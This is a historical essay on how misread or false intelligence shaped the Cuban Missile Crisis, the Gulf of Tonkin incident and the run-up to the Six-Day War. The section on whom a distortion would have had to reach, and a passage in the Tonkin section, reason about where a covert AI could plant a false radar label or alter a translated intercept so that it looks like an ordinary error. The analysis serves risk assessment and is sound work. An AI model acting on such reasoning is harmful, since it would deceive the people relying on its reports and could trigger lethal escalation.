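Soviet forces in Cuba spent Friday night expecting an American attack. At about eight on Saturday morning their commander, General Issa Pliev, ordered them to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. An hour later their radar detected a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson.

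In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs what happened next. Anderson photographed missile sites for more than an hour while regimental commanders demanded permission to shoot. Pliev had forbidden anyone to fire on American planes without his direct order, but he had kidney disease and had gone to rest after being up all night. His deputies could not reach him. When a radar operator said the plane would be gone in five minutes, General Stepan Grechko decided to shoot it down, telling his colleague Leonid Garbuz that they would probably both have to answer for it. Garbuz agreed. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed Anderson.

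The generals knew the plane was on reconnaissance. They broke a rule because they had minutes to decide and the one man who could have refused them was asleep or ill. (Sergei Khrushchev maintains that Moscow had not categorically forbidden them to fire, while Plokhy says its orders were explicit.) Washington then misread the shooting. Kennedy called it an escalation and asked how it fitted with Khrushchev's letter of the night before. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said he did not know how to interpret it. But the Soviet defense minister thought his own officers had been "too hasty" and told Pliev so by telegram the next day (Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*).

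Captain Charles Maultsby had flown another U-2 toward the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, but the northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars. Around noon, Washington time, he crossed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, the peninsula facing Alaska. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him but could not shoot him down. Nuclear-armed American fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home.

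The Air Force could follow all this by listening to Soviet air defense communications, but it told almost nobody. According to the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute at George Washington University whose account draws on work by the journalist Michael Dobbs, McNamara first heard of the flight at 1:41 pm, after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace and run out of fuel. Kennedy heard four minutes later. Navigators could not share the tracking information with the pilot because the eavesdropping was secret. Kennedy remarked that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word" (National Security Archive (2022)). Khrushchev wrote to him the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

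If they had, the only people who could have explained to Moscow what the flight was would not have known they needed to, and there was no hotline yet. The Air Force's information was accurate but reached its readers more than an hour and a half late.

The third incident took place at sea, where American ships were using practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know that each submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. One submarine, B-59, had exhausted its batteries by the evening of the 27th. Its captain was Valentin Savitsky, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard.

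In the best-known version, three officers had to consent to a nuclear launch, and two agreed but Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells this version but warns that the details are controversial. Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio intercept unit, did not remember a vote. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans, then calmed himself, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

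In Arkhipov's own account, the danger came after the boat had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) has translated his only known public statement about it, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. He described planes passing 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing cannon alongside the boat. The captain came up blinded and shocked, Arkhipov said, and could have ordered an emergency dive, thinking he was under attack. After a couple of minutes it became clear that the planes were not firing at the submarine. Arkhipov did not mention his own part in this and said almost nothing about nuclear weapons.

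Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said more bluntly in a 2012 interview that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signaling officer and his equipment were in the way. By his account, Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and the B-59 officers who support his account did not witness the exchange on the tower either.

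Savitsky's orders did not make clear when he could use the nuclear torpedo. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022), an admiral had said before departure that the submarines would use it if the Americans attacked them, but the written orders the captains opened at sea allowed it only on instructions from Moscow.

The evidence supports the conclusion that Savitsky mistook signals for an attack and that Arkhipov helped to correct him. How close B-59 came to firing is much less certain. The popular story of a formal veto makes the safeguard sound more reliable than it probably was. In the other accounts, the safeguard was that a second officer happened to be there and stayed calm, and in Ketov's account it also depended on a blocked stairway.

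### Kennedy and the plan to retaliate

Washington had the delays and disagreements that the friction argument relies on. Washington Monthly recounts that during the first week a general wanted to bomb Cuba immediately, a senior diplomat wanted to negotiate and a cabinet member suggested a summit. Heitchue writes that the ExComm initially favored military options and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, never stopped recommending an air strike. Kennedy had six days to move away from that advice because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles.

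The debate also made people think through what would follow from their own proposals. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, advised a strike on the missiles. He predicted that the Soviets would respond by destroying American missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to destroy a base inside the Soviet Union. When asked what would happen after that, he said that one had to hope for cooler heads.

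The loss of Anderson's plane was a harder test, because the ExComm had made its decision in advance. On 23 October it had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. Four days later the Soviets shot one down, and Kennedy held back. Sergei Khrushchev writes that Kennedy first wanted to know whether it was a chance attack or a sign that Moscow had hardened its position, but nobody in the room could tell him. Kennedy had no better information than the advisers who wanted to strike, but he allowed for the possibility that it was bad.

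That evening Robert Kennedy offered Dobrynin the secret removal of the missiles in Turkey. The president also had a fallback, which Rusk disclosed only in 1987. On the president's instructions, Rusk had dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, for U Thant to issue as his own. It proposed an open trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, so that the president could accept a United Nations proposal instead of a Soviet demand. Cordier was to pass it on only when he received a signal, which never came. The story depends on Rusk's memory, and it doesn't show whether the president would have gone through with the trade. But it suggests that a Soviet refusal on the 28th would not have led straight to an invasion.

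Much of this friction came from President Kennedy. The plan the ExComm had already approved and the advice of the military chiefs both pointed toward a strike, but he held off. A different president with the same procedures might have bombed the site that afternoon.

### The speech that was a repeat

On Sunday the 28th Khrushchev met his colleagues in the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling body, at a country house outside Moscow. Sergei Khrushchev says his father was arguing at length for accepting Kennedy's terms when an aide brought in an intelligence report that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock. Khrushchev asked whose time that was, and a general said Moscow's. That left only a few hours, and everyone assumed the president was about to announce an invasion. Khrushchev decided to broadcast his acceptance over the radio at once.

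American television was going to repeat Kennedy's speech of 22 October. Nobody has explained how Soviet intelligence mistook the repeat for a new address.

The false report probably did not change Khrushchev's decision, although this looks like a clear case of such a report helping to end a crisis. Plokhy writes that Khrushchev had made up his mind before the meeting and only wanted approval. According to Plokhy, a key reason was the shooting down of Anderson's plane, which had shown Khrushchev that he was losing control of his officers. Khrushchev also had Dobrynin's account of an exhausted, red-eyed Robert Kennedy describing the pressure on his brother to invade.

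The false report mattered more for its effect on the timing. Radio Moscow broadcast the acceptance at 9 am in Washington, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. American reconnaissance planes were due over Cuba an hour later, and Castro had ordered his gunners to shoot at them. Sergei Khrushchev says that McNamara canceled the flight as soon as he read the message. A slower reply through the embassies might have arrived after another pilot had been killed.

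The same fear of invasion led others to act much more dangerously. It was part of why the Soviet generals in Cuba were so quick to fire. Castro, who expected an attack within one to three days, wrote to Khrushchev that the Americans must not be allowed to deliver the first nuclear strike. Khrushchev took this as a proposal to start a nuclear war and became more determined to get the missiles out. Someone trying to cause a war with a false report of invasion would have needed to know which of these men would read it and how he would react.

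### What American intelligence missed

Meanwhile the ExComm was considering an invasion of Cuba, whose defenses it seriously underestimated. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the official estimates of Soviet troops on the island, as traced by Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department. They rose from 4,500 on 3 October to between 8,000 and 10,000 on 22 October, and even the retrospective estimate in early 1963 was only 22,000. A Soviet general later put the true figure at 41,902.

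Task Force W, the CIA's Cuban operations group, had come much closer. According to an officer's testimony cited by Heitchue, it had estimated 45,000 to 50,000 Soviet military personnel in September. The officer was certain that the CIA's analysts received this figure, but he did not know what became of it. One suggested explanation is that the analysts expected to find a training mission and interpreted the evidence that way, which would not require a hostile party to suppress the better estimate.

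The Americans also did not know that the island held 98 tactical nuclear warheads meant for use against an invading force. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal defense weapon. They identified a Luna launcher, and the president's intelligence summary of 27 October correctly described it as able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Military planners still thought nuclear use was unlikely.

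Whether local commanders had authority to fire these weapons remains in dispute. A draft order would have allowed it if the Americans attacked and Moscow could not be reached, but the defense minister never signed it. Some Soviet veterans said they had received the same permission orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its order. The commanders could still physically have fired the weapons, and the Archive thinks they very likely would have if the Americans had landed.

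Garthoff finds it ironic that a full picture of the Soviet force would have made the crisis considerably harder to resolve. Kennedy could hardly have promised not to invade in exchange for the removal of the long-range missiles if he had known that dozens of other nuclear weapons would remain. But not knowing about those weapons also made an invasion look much less dangerous than it was, which did no harm because Kennedy chose to bargain.

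### Luck or control

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, praised the president's handling of the crisis as "brilliantly controlled". Sergei Khrushchev gives his father equal credit, though he also says the world was lucky. Norris agrees that both leaders did everything they could to prevent a nuclear war, but adds that things happened that they neither knew about nor controlled.

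Others attribute the outcome mainly to luck. Martin Sherwin argues in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) that the leaders' skill was not enough to explain why the world escaped, and he emphasizes B-59. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), objects to the way people infer from a nuclear crisis ending well that somebody had it under control. Testing that inference requires looking for moments when control had failed and the outcome was still good. Dobbs, too, treats the crisis as a lesson in the limits of presidential power.

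The crisis did include the kind of moments that Pelopidas asks for. Kennedy's caution did not affect whether Soviet fighters could reach Maultsby's altitude, and Khrushchev's did not affect who was standing next to Savitsky. But each was only the first step toward a war. When Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, in breach of their orders, the two leaders responded by settling faster. That example makes the argument for control strong for conventional incidents. A nuclear torpedo exploding among American destroyers would have been a far more severe test, and it is hard to be confident that Kennedy would have waited to find out whether Moscow had ordered it.

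The leaders' aversion to war made it unlikely that a decision in either capital would start one, but it offered much less protection against a decision made in a few minutes by a frightened officer far from both capitals. It is therefore probably wrong to ask whether luck or control decided the crisis as a whole.

### Whom a distortion would have had to reach

To push Kennedy into attacking, a small distortion would probably have had to exploit his uncertainty about who had decided to shoot down Anderson's plane. A briefing could have presented the shooting as Khrushchev's decision and left out the possibility that a local officer had acted alone, without inventing any facts. But Kennedy raised that possibility himself, and he had advisers, a diplomatic channel and a strong wish to find a way out. A false report that the Soviets had shot down a second plane might have been more likely to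 provoke an attack. The Air Force would have known the report was false as soon as the pilot landed, but American bombers might already have been on their way.

Khrushchev received at least two misleading reports that war was close, and both times he became more willing to settle. To make him less willing, someone would have had to convince him that the Americans would invade no matter what he conceded. That is a much larger claim than giving the wrong time for a television speech, and Robert Kennedy's conversations with Dobrynin would have contradicted it.

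The officers on the scene were far easier to influence. Grechko acted on a radar operator's estimate of when a plane would leave, and Savitsky on a glimpse of lights and gunfire. Like people who watch early-warning screens, each had one or two colleagues at hand and no time to consult a superior. An error of a few minutes or one mistaken label might have been enough to sway them.

A covert AI that summarizes reports for a president would be poorly placed to exploit this. One that classifies radar tracks or interprets a ship's signals would be much better placed, and a false label from it could look like an ordinary technical mistake. It would still control only the first shot. Whether war followed would depend on the people in the capitals, who in 1962 had already let one shot that day pass without going to war and did not know how many more times they could do so.

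## The Gulf of Tonkin reports of August 1964

Less than two years after Kennedy declined to retaliate for a real attack, his successor, Lyndon Johnson, bombed North Vietnam in response to one that had not happened. American and North Vietnamese forces had fought two days before the false report, so a crisis was already under way. The fullest account of how the report came to be accepted is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which Robert Hanyok wrote as a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

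### The attack of 2 August

The destroyer USS Maddox was collecting intelligence off the coast of North Vietnam, which was supporting a communist insurgency in the South. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under OPLAN 34A, a secret program that the United States planned and supplied. American officials managed the two missions separately and did not expect North Vietnam to connect them. But on the night of 30 July the commandos shelled the island of Hon Me, and by the morning of 1 August the Maddox was nine miles from it.

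American intelligence worked well on 2 August. At 10:02 am local time, 11 hours ahead of Washington, the NSA warned commands in the region of a possible attack, though it left the destroyer Maddox off the list of recipients. At 11:44 am Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, intercepted a message that mentioned torpedoes, and alerted the ship. Three torpedo boats appeared on the Maddox's radar at about 2 pm. The Maddox fired three warning shots at 3:05, and the boats attacked. The ship's guns and jets from the carrier Ticonderoga damaged all three boats, and the Maddox was left with one bullet hole.

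Johnson sent a protest and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, but did not retaliate. One likely reason is that the NSA had also intercepted an order from naval headquarters telling the boats not to fight by day, which suggested that Hanoi had lost control of them. North Vietnamese officials said in 1997 that a local naval command had ordered the attack (Prados, 2004, *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*).

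### The night of 4 August

At 6:15 pm on 4 August, the Marines at Phu Bai sent an urgent alert that North Vietnam might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night. They had intercepted part of a message telling three boats to prepare for *hanh quan*. They took the phrase to mean military operations, but it can also mean a long movement or voyage, and the message named no target. A Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged torpedo boat. San Miguel gave its version a lower priority, so that version went out about two hours after the shooting stopped.

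Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, thought the Marines had intercepted a plan to attack him and did not know that the alert was an interpretation. The night was stormy, and one important radar on each ship was out of order. From about 9:40 pm the destroyers fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts that appeared and vanished on all sides, and they reported over two dozen torpedoes. The sonar operators were mostly hearing their own ships' propellers, whose noise bounced off the rudders in sharp turns. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

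Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick radioed his superiors that many of the contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonarmen and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". People usually quote this message, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) also prints one he sent 81 minutes later, in which he said he was certain that the original ambush was genuine and found only the rest confusing.

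### The decision in Washington

The Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events* (1964), which officials completed later that month, gives the sequence in Washington time.

- **9:12 am.** McNamara, still secretary of defense, telephones Johnson about the intelligence warning.
- **9:25 am.** McNamara and his staff start going through folders of possible targets.
- **1:04 to 2:50 pm.** Over lunch, Johnson agrees to a swift air strike.
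- **1:27 pm.** Herrick sends his doubts. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, relays them to the Pentagon by telephone at 1:59.
- **4:08 pm.** Sharp tells McNamara there is a "slight possibility" that no attack took place, and recommends holding the order to strike.
- **4:47 pm.** McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet to settle whether the attack happened.
- **4:49 pm.** The Pentagon sends the strike order to Sharp's headquarters.
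- **5:23 pm.** Sharp says that an intercepted message has removed his doubts.
- **10:43 pm.** The first aircraft take off.
- **11:36 pm.** Johnson announces the strikes on radio and television.

The Pentagon sent the strike order two minutes into the meeting that was supposed to establish whether the attack had happened. McNamara could still have stopped the strike, and he had told Sharp to get the aircraft ready while they waited for confirmation. But he also did not want news of the attack to come out before the government could say how it was responding. Daniel Ellsberg, who read the cables as they came in, recalls in *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets* that Washington had no direct voice contact with the destroyers, so McNamara could not simply ask Herrick what had happened.

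American aircraft flew 64 sorties against patrol boat bases and an oil depot. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two of the planes. One pilot died and the other was captured.

### One intercept and five proofs

Sharp changed his mind because of a translation the NSA had issued at about 3:30 pm. In it, a North Vietnamese naval unit claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Sharp told the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far", according to the transcript quoted in Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

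McNamara and the chiefs based their conclusion on five pieces of evidence. Two of these, the shots at American aircraft and the loss of two boats, came from this single translation. Another was Sharp's judgment, which rested partly on the translation, though he also mentioned new reports from the Turner Joy. The other two were sightings of a searchlight and of cockpit lights, by sailors whom the Phu Bai alert had led to expect an attack. No item was clearly independent of the two intelligence mistakes, although the list looked like five checks on the destroyers' story. Nobody at the meeting seems to have noticed this common-cause failure.

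Hanyok found several faults in the translation.

San Miguel had reported that the North Vietnamese sacrificed two "comrades". The NSA changed this to ships in its version. The historian Edwin Moïse, whose 1996 book on the incident Hanyok calls the most complete to date, argued that a Vietnamese sentence about losing two comrades could hardly mean two ships.

The North Vietnamese had logged the message for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Their clerks encrypted slowly, by hand, so someone must have written it at about the time the supposed battle began, too early to report how it ended. The NSA left the relevant times off its translation.

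The translation combined two separate messages. One probably described the casualties of 2 August. The other described aircraft falling into the sea, probably because distant observers had mistaken American flares or star shells for falling aircraft that evening. Moïse had noticed the resemblance between the texts from heavily censored copies.

The original Vietnamese text is missing from the NSA's archive, and so is a fuller translation by San Miguel. Nobody has been able to establish who changed the word or why.

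A linguist who was there recalled that the analysts were unsure whether the message referred to that night's events. They decided that it did, by what Hanyok calls a mental coin toss, because the time of interception matched the time of the reported battle. Officials then relied on the message to conclude that the destroyers' reports were true, even though the analysts had used those reports to interpret it.

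### Why the other checks failed

Just as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai in effect corrected its alert, reporting that the torpedo boat it had named was waiting for a tow. The NSA responded by suggesting that boats from another base had carried out the attack. Hanyok calculates that they would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, well beyond their top speed. The agency also never told its readers that it had heard no radio orders to attacking boats, though it had picked up such orders on 2 August.

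At a National Security Council meeting that evening, Carl Rowan, the head of the US Information Agency, asked whether they knew for a fact that the attack had taken place. McNamara answered that they would know definitely in the morning and that for now only highly classified information "nails down the incident", according to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Nobody suggested waiting until morning, and every member approved the plan. The CIA's director, John McCone, told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were reacting defensively to raids on their islands, but he did not question whether the attack had occurred.

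Congress was worse informed. On 6 August McNamara told senators that the Navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese raids and was not aware of them. The next day the House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized the president to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Johnson signed it on 10 August. The U.S. Naval Institute article accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence. The record supports the charge at least on the raids, since he had told Johnson privately on 3 August that they had a bearing on the first attack, and no analyst was responsible for that omission from his testimony.

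### What the NSA left out, and Hanyok's view of why

Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports and translations relevant to the supposed attack. The NSA's October 1964 chronology used six of them, all of which could suggest that North Vietnam was planning or carrying out an attack. The other 53 included evidence that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging damaged boats and did not know where the destroyers were. These counts are the basis for the often repeated figure that the agency withheld nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts.

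Most of this selection happened after the bombing, so the figure can mislead. The NSA asked its field stations for all their intercepts only on 7 August, and some translations did not exist until then. On 4 August, the damage came from two bad reports and the agency's failure to draw attention to the few good ones. The later selection kept the mistake from coming to light. When senators investigated in 1968, they received the same chronology.

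Hanyok thinks the staff believed that the attack had happened, explained away the evidence against it, and then deliberately presented what fitted. He does not think that anyone forged evidence or organized a conspiracy. The staff firmly denied that the administration had pressed them for a particular answer, and Hanyok also rejects that idea. The team handling the intercepts probably had fewer than ten people, who worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours with inexperienced linguists, but he gives these conditions little weight because the selective use of evidence continued long after the crisis had passed. Some analysts had doubts, but the middle managers were more confident, and the doubts seem not to have been raised forcefully, if at all, in briefings at the Pentagon.

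Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, disputed this in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no second attack, but maintained that the October chronology was an internal history, that the agency had sent its customers all the intercepts, and that the strikes rested mainly on eyewitness accounts. He also pointed out that the uncertainty over "comrades" reached the president. But Johnson recalled experts telling him that the word could mean either boats or men, and Hanyok replies that in Vietnamese it cannot mean boats. Giles's point about the eyewitnesses is stronger, because Johnson had agreed to the strike before the NSA issued its translation. The translation overcame the hesitation that followed his agreement.

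Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001. According to the NSA's *Gulf of Tonkin* page, the agency released it to the public on 30 November 2005, more than 41 years after the strikes.

### Whether the report was the cause or the occasion

The administration was prepared for such an incident. William Bundy, a senior State Department official, had drafted a congressional resolution in June, and military planners had selected 98 targets in North Vietnam. Johnson had shelved the resolution because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. His Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, was demanding toughness, and an attack on American ships let Johnson look moderate and firm at once. A few days later, Johnson joked that the sailors had been shooting at flying fish. Prados calls the incident a pretext, and the historian H. R. McMaster accuses Johnson and McNamara of using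 a questionable report to justify their policy to voters.

But a president looking for any excuse would have used the real attack on 2 August. The report of a second attack persuaded him partly because there had been a first. Rusk, still secretary of state, argued that Hanoi's decision to attack again was more serious than its decision to attack once, which would have been a reasonable inference if the report had been true.

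Without the false report, there would probably have been no air strikes on 5 August and no nearly unanimous vote that week. A larger American war would still have been likely. Communist forces attacked an American air base in November and another in February 1965, and Johnson began sustained bombing after the February attack. The report may have affected the timing of the first strikes and the political terms of the war more than whether the war happened, although it is harder to settle how much of the blame for the war falls on the report.

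The case shows that a few people in the middle of an intelligence agency can influence a president within hours if he is ready to believe them, even if they don't want a war. Software that translates and condenses intercepts would do much the same work, and a covert AI doing that work could mislead readers just by changing one noun or omitting a time of transmission. But it would also need a recent real attack, frightened sailors, and a government in a hurry, as in 1964.

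On 18 September two other American destroyers in the Gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military again prepared a retaliatory strike. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for wreckage the next morning, as Herrick had suggested in August. The searchers found no debris, and Johnson, who already had the congressional resolution he wanted, did not retaliate.

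## The false warning that preceded the Six-Day War of 1967

After the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, American bombers took off before anyone had established whether it had happened. Egypt did check the false report it received in May 1967 that Israel was about to invade Syria. It sent its chief of staff to investigate and learned within about two days that the report was wrong, but three weeks later it was still at war with Israel.

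### A border already tense

Syria's radical government, which had come to power in a coup in February 1966, backed Palestinian guerrilla raids into Israel, and Israel retaliated. The Soviet Union armed both Syria and Egypt and wanted the Syrian regime to survive. With Soviet encouragement, Syria and Egypt signed a mutual defense pact in November 1966. The pact tied Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, the leading figure of Arab nationalism, to an ally he could not control.

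On 7 April 1967 a border clash led to Israel's deepest air strikes into Syria yet, and other Arab governments criticized Egypt for doing so little. King Hussein of Jordan taunted Egypt's president, Nasser, for hiding behind the United Nations Emergency Force, which had stood between Egypt and Israel since their 1956 war. On 12 May the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, warned Syria of a severe response if raids on Israel did not stop.

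Moscow had raised false alarms before. The CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), which the agency declassified in 2007, describes a Soviet note of October 1966 accusing Israel of massing troops on the Syrian border. A UN investigation failed to support the charge, but a Soviet newspaper made a similar one the following February. *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (2003), by the Israeli researcher Isabella Ginor, reports that Israel counted at least eight such warnings before the one that preceded the war.

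### The warning and the check

On 13 May the Soviets told Egypt that Israel had gathered about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Hassan Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* uses Egyptian records to identify at least three channels for the warning. Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow, and it also reached Cairo through Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry. The three versions agreed because they all came from the Soviet government.

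American intelligence intercepted one of the Egyptian messages relaying the warning. The message said the attack would come between 17 and 21 May and passed on Soviet advice to be prepared, stay calm and not be drawn into fighting. According to the CIA study, the Arabs "were to take the information but not the advice."

Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded Egypt's armed forces, issued a battle order on 14 May citing "reliable reports" of huge Israeli concentrations, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* (1967). JTA's *Nasser Places All Egyptian Forces on Alert* reported long columns of troops and artillery driving through central Cairo. The chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, went to Damascus the same day to coordinate with the Syrians and see the situation for himself.

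Fawzi found no sign of Israeli concentrations, and the Syrians were not on the alert he would have expected from an army about to be invaded. He reported this to Amer on 15 May. *Rethinking the Six-Day War* (Karsh, Glickman and Inbar, 2017) says that Egyptian military intelligence and a UN inspection reached the same conclusion. The historian Guy Laron writes that Egypt learned the warning was false on the evening of 14 May or, at the latest, on 15 May.

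This check was much better than any made on the Tonkin report before the bombing. Fawzi, a senior officer, went to the area himself instead of relying on the original source, and told Amer, who was in command, what he had found. But Amer had sent the army into Sinai without waiting for him. Fawzi recalled in his memoirs that Amer showed no reaction to the news. Fawzi then began to believe that the Israeli troop concentrations were not the only reason for the deployment, or even the main one.

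What Nasser believed is less certain. Fawzi's account concerns Amer, and on 22 May Nasser was still publicly calling the Soviet information accurate. He could have learned the truth from other sources, since Israel, the United States and the UN secretary-general, U Thant, had all denied the report.

### How the response outgrew the report

Richard Parker, political counselor at the American embassy in Cairo during the crisis, argues in *The June War* (1992) that Egypt had an easy way out at this point. In his view, it could have announced on 15 or 16 May that its troop movements had deterred Israel, called them off and taken considerable credit. Fawzi's finding would even have supported this claim, because successful deterrence would also have left the border empty. Egypt could therefore still have stopped after its first step. It went on partly because that step had been so successful. Nasser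 had put his army back into the Sinai, which had been effectively demilitarized since 1956, and Israel had made no serious response.

On the night of 16 May an Egyptian brigadier handed the UN commander a letter from Fawzi asking him to withdraw his observation posts from the border. In the letter, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes, Fawzi wrote that Egyptian troops were in Sinai in case Israel attacked an Arab country. He had reported the day before that he could find no preparations for such an attack. On 18 May Egypt asked the whole UN force to leave, and U Thant agreed.

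The withdrawal created a new problem at Sharm el-Sheikh, a post near the Strait of Tiran, through which ships reach the Israeli port of Eilat. While UN soldiers were there, Nasser could let Israeli ships pass without embarrassment. Once his own soldiers replaced them, he had to either stop the ships or be seen letting them through. Muhammad Heikal, a newspaper editor close to Nasser, later argued that occupying the post had left Nasser no choice but to close the strait. Heikal was defending his friend, and Nasser could have let the ships through, though he would have lost some of the prestige he had just won.

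On 21 May Nasser told his cabinet that the troops in Sinai had made the chances of war fifty-fifty and that closing the strait would make war certain. Sadat remembered that only the prime minister, Sidqi Sulayman, asked for more patience. Nasser announced the closure the next day, and Eshkol repeated that Israel would treat interference with its shipping as an act of aggression.

According to the CIA study, Israel mobilized its reserves only after Egypt began its build-up, but by 26 May its forces were close to full mobilization. Nasser had sent his army to face an Israeli threat that didn't exist, and Israel's response had created a real one. Even if both sides had then been convinced that the 11 brigades in the 13 May report were imaginary, they would still have had good reason to keep their armies where they were.

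Even the Soviets tried to calm the Arabs. In late May they told the Arabs that Israel was not going to attack, though the CIA's analyst thought the Soviets were referring to the supposed invasion of Syria and had not considered a war over the strait. On May 26 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told a visiting Egyptian delegation that Egypt had prevailed politically and militarily, and that "what you achieved is enough." When the Egyptian war minister, Shams Badran, was asked what more Egypt wanted, he said "nothing." But Egypt did not reopen the strait, and there is no indication that the Soviets asked it to.

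According to Elbahtimy, however, Nasser had told Badran that the main purpose of the visit was to give the impression of Soviet backing. In a speech on 29 May, Nasser announced that Kosygin had promised to let no country intervene, but left out the advice to be satisfied. Egypt's ambassador in Moscow later blamed Badran for reporting that the Soviets would help in a war, which he said they had never promised. As with the warning two weeks before, the Egyptian government kept the part of the Soviet message that encouraged action.

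King Hussein, who had mocked Nasser at the start of the crisis, flew to Cairo on 30 May and signed a defense agreement. Israel attacked on 5 June, destroying about 80% of the warplanes of Egypt, Syria and Jordan on the ground. In its decision, quoted in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007), the Israeli government said that the three countries' armies were deployed for an attack that threatened Israel's existence. Kurtulus doubts that the circumstances justify calling the strike pre-emptive, but the deployments that Israel cited were real, and the first of them had begun with the false report.

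### Why Moscow sent the warning

Ginor argues that the warning was disinformation, part of a plan at the highest level to make Egypt provoke an Israeli strike so that Soviet forces could intervene against the "aggressor". If she is right, a third party deliberately set two others at war. She cites the build-up of the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean from early 1967, and veterans who remembered orders for a landing in Israel and a list of bombing targets there. *Foxbats over Dimona*, which she wrote with Gideon Remez, argues that the scheme aimed to eliminate Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona, according to a sympathetic review, *The Soviets' Six-Day War* (Middle East Forum, 2007). The New York Sun, which also ran the review, quotes the historian Michael Oren as saying he found no documentary evidence for the thesis. *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* (2008), edited by Ro'i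 and Morozov, opposes it directly.

Both sides use the same document, a secret report that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave to his party's Central Committee on 20 June 1967. Brezhnev said that the Politburo, the party's ruling body, had decided to warn Egypt and Syria. Ginor argues, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, that this disproves the idea that Moscow blundered into the war because a local official acted on his own. But the Politburo could have approved the warning while wrongly believing it was true. Brezhnev also complained that Nasser had closed the strait without consulting Moscow, which is an odd complaint if the warning was meant to provoke Israel. However, Brezhnev was explaining away a disaster. Uri Bar-Noi (2003), in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, accepts the report's general picture but finds its tone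 apologetic.

The Soviet advice to stay calm is also evidence against a plot, but it is weaker than it seems, because a government that wanted Israel to fire first would also tell Egypt not to attack. Kosygin's suggestion that Egypt had already achieved enough is harder to explain as part of such a plot.

Soviet officials told Parker in Moscow in 1990 that the warning was an honest error. The report had been in their intelligence system, they said, and nobody had evaluated it properly. Senior people believed it because it fitted what they already thought of Israel, and they said they had passed it on as a friendly gesture. Parker calls this a defense of incompetence and finds it at least as plausible as conspiracy. The CIA's analyst thought it more likely that the Soviets did not believe the story and were using it to prod Nasser or frighten the Syrians into caution. In that case, the warning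 would have been a deliberate falsehood but not an attempt to start a war.

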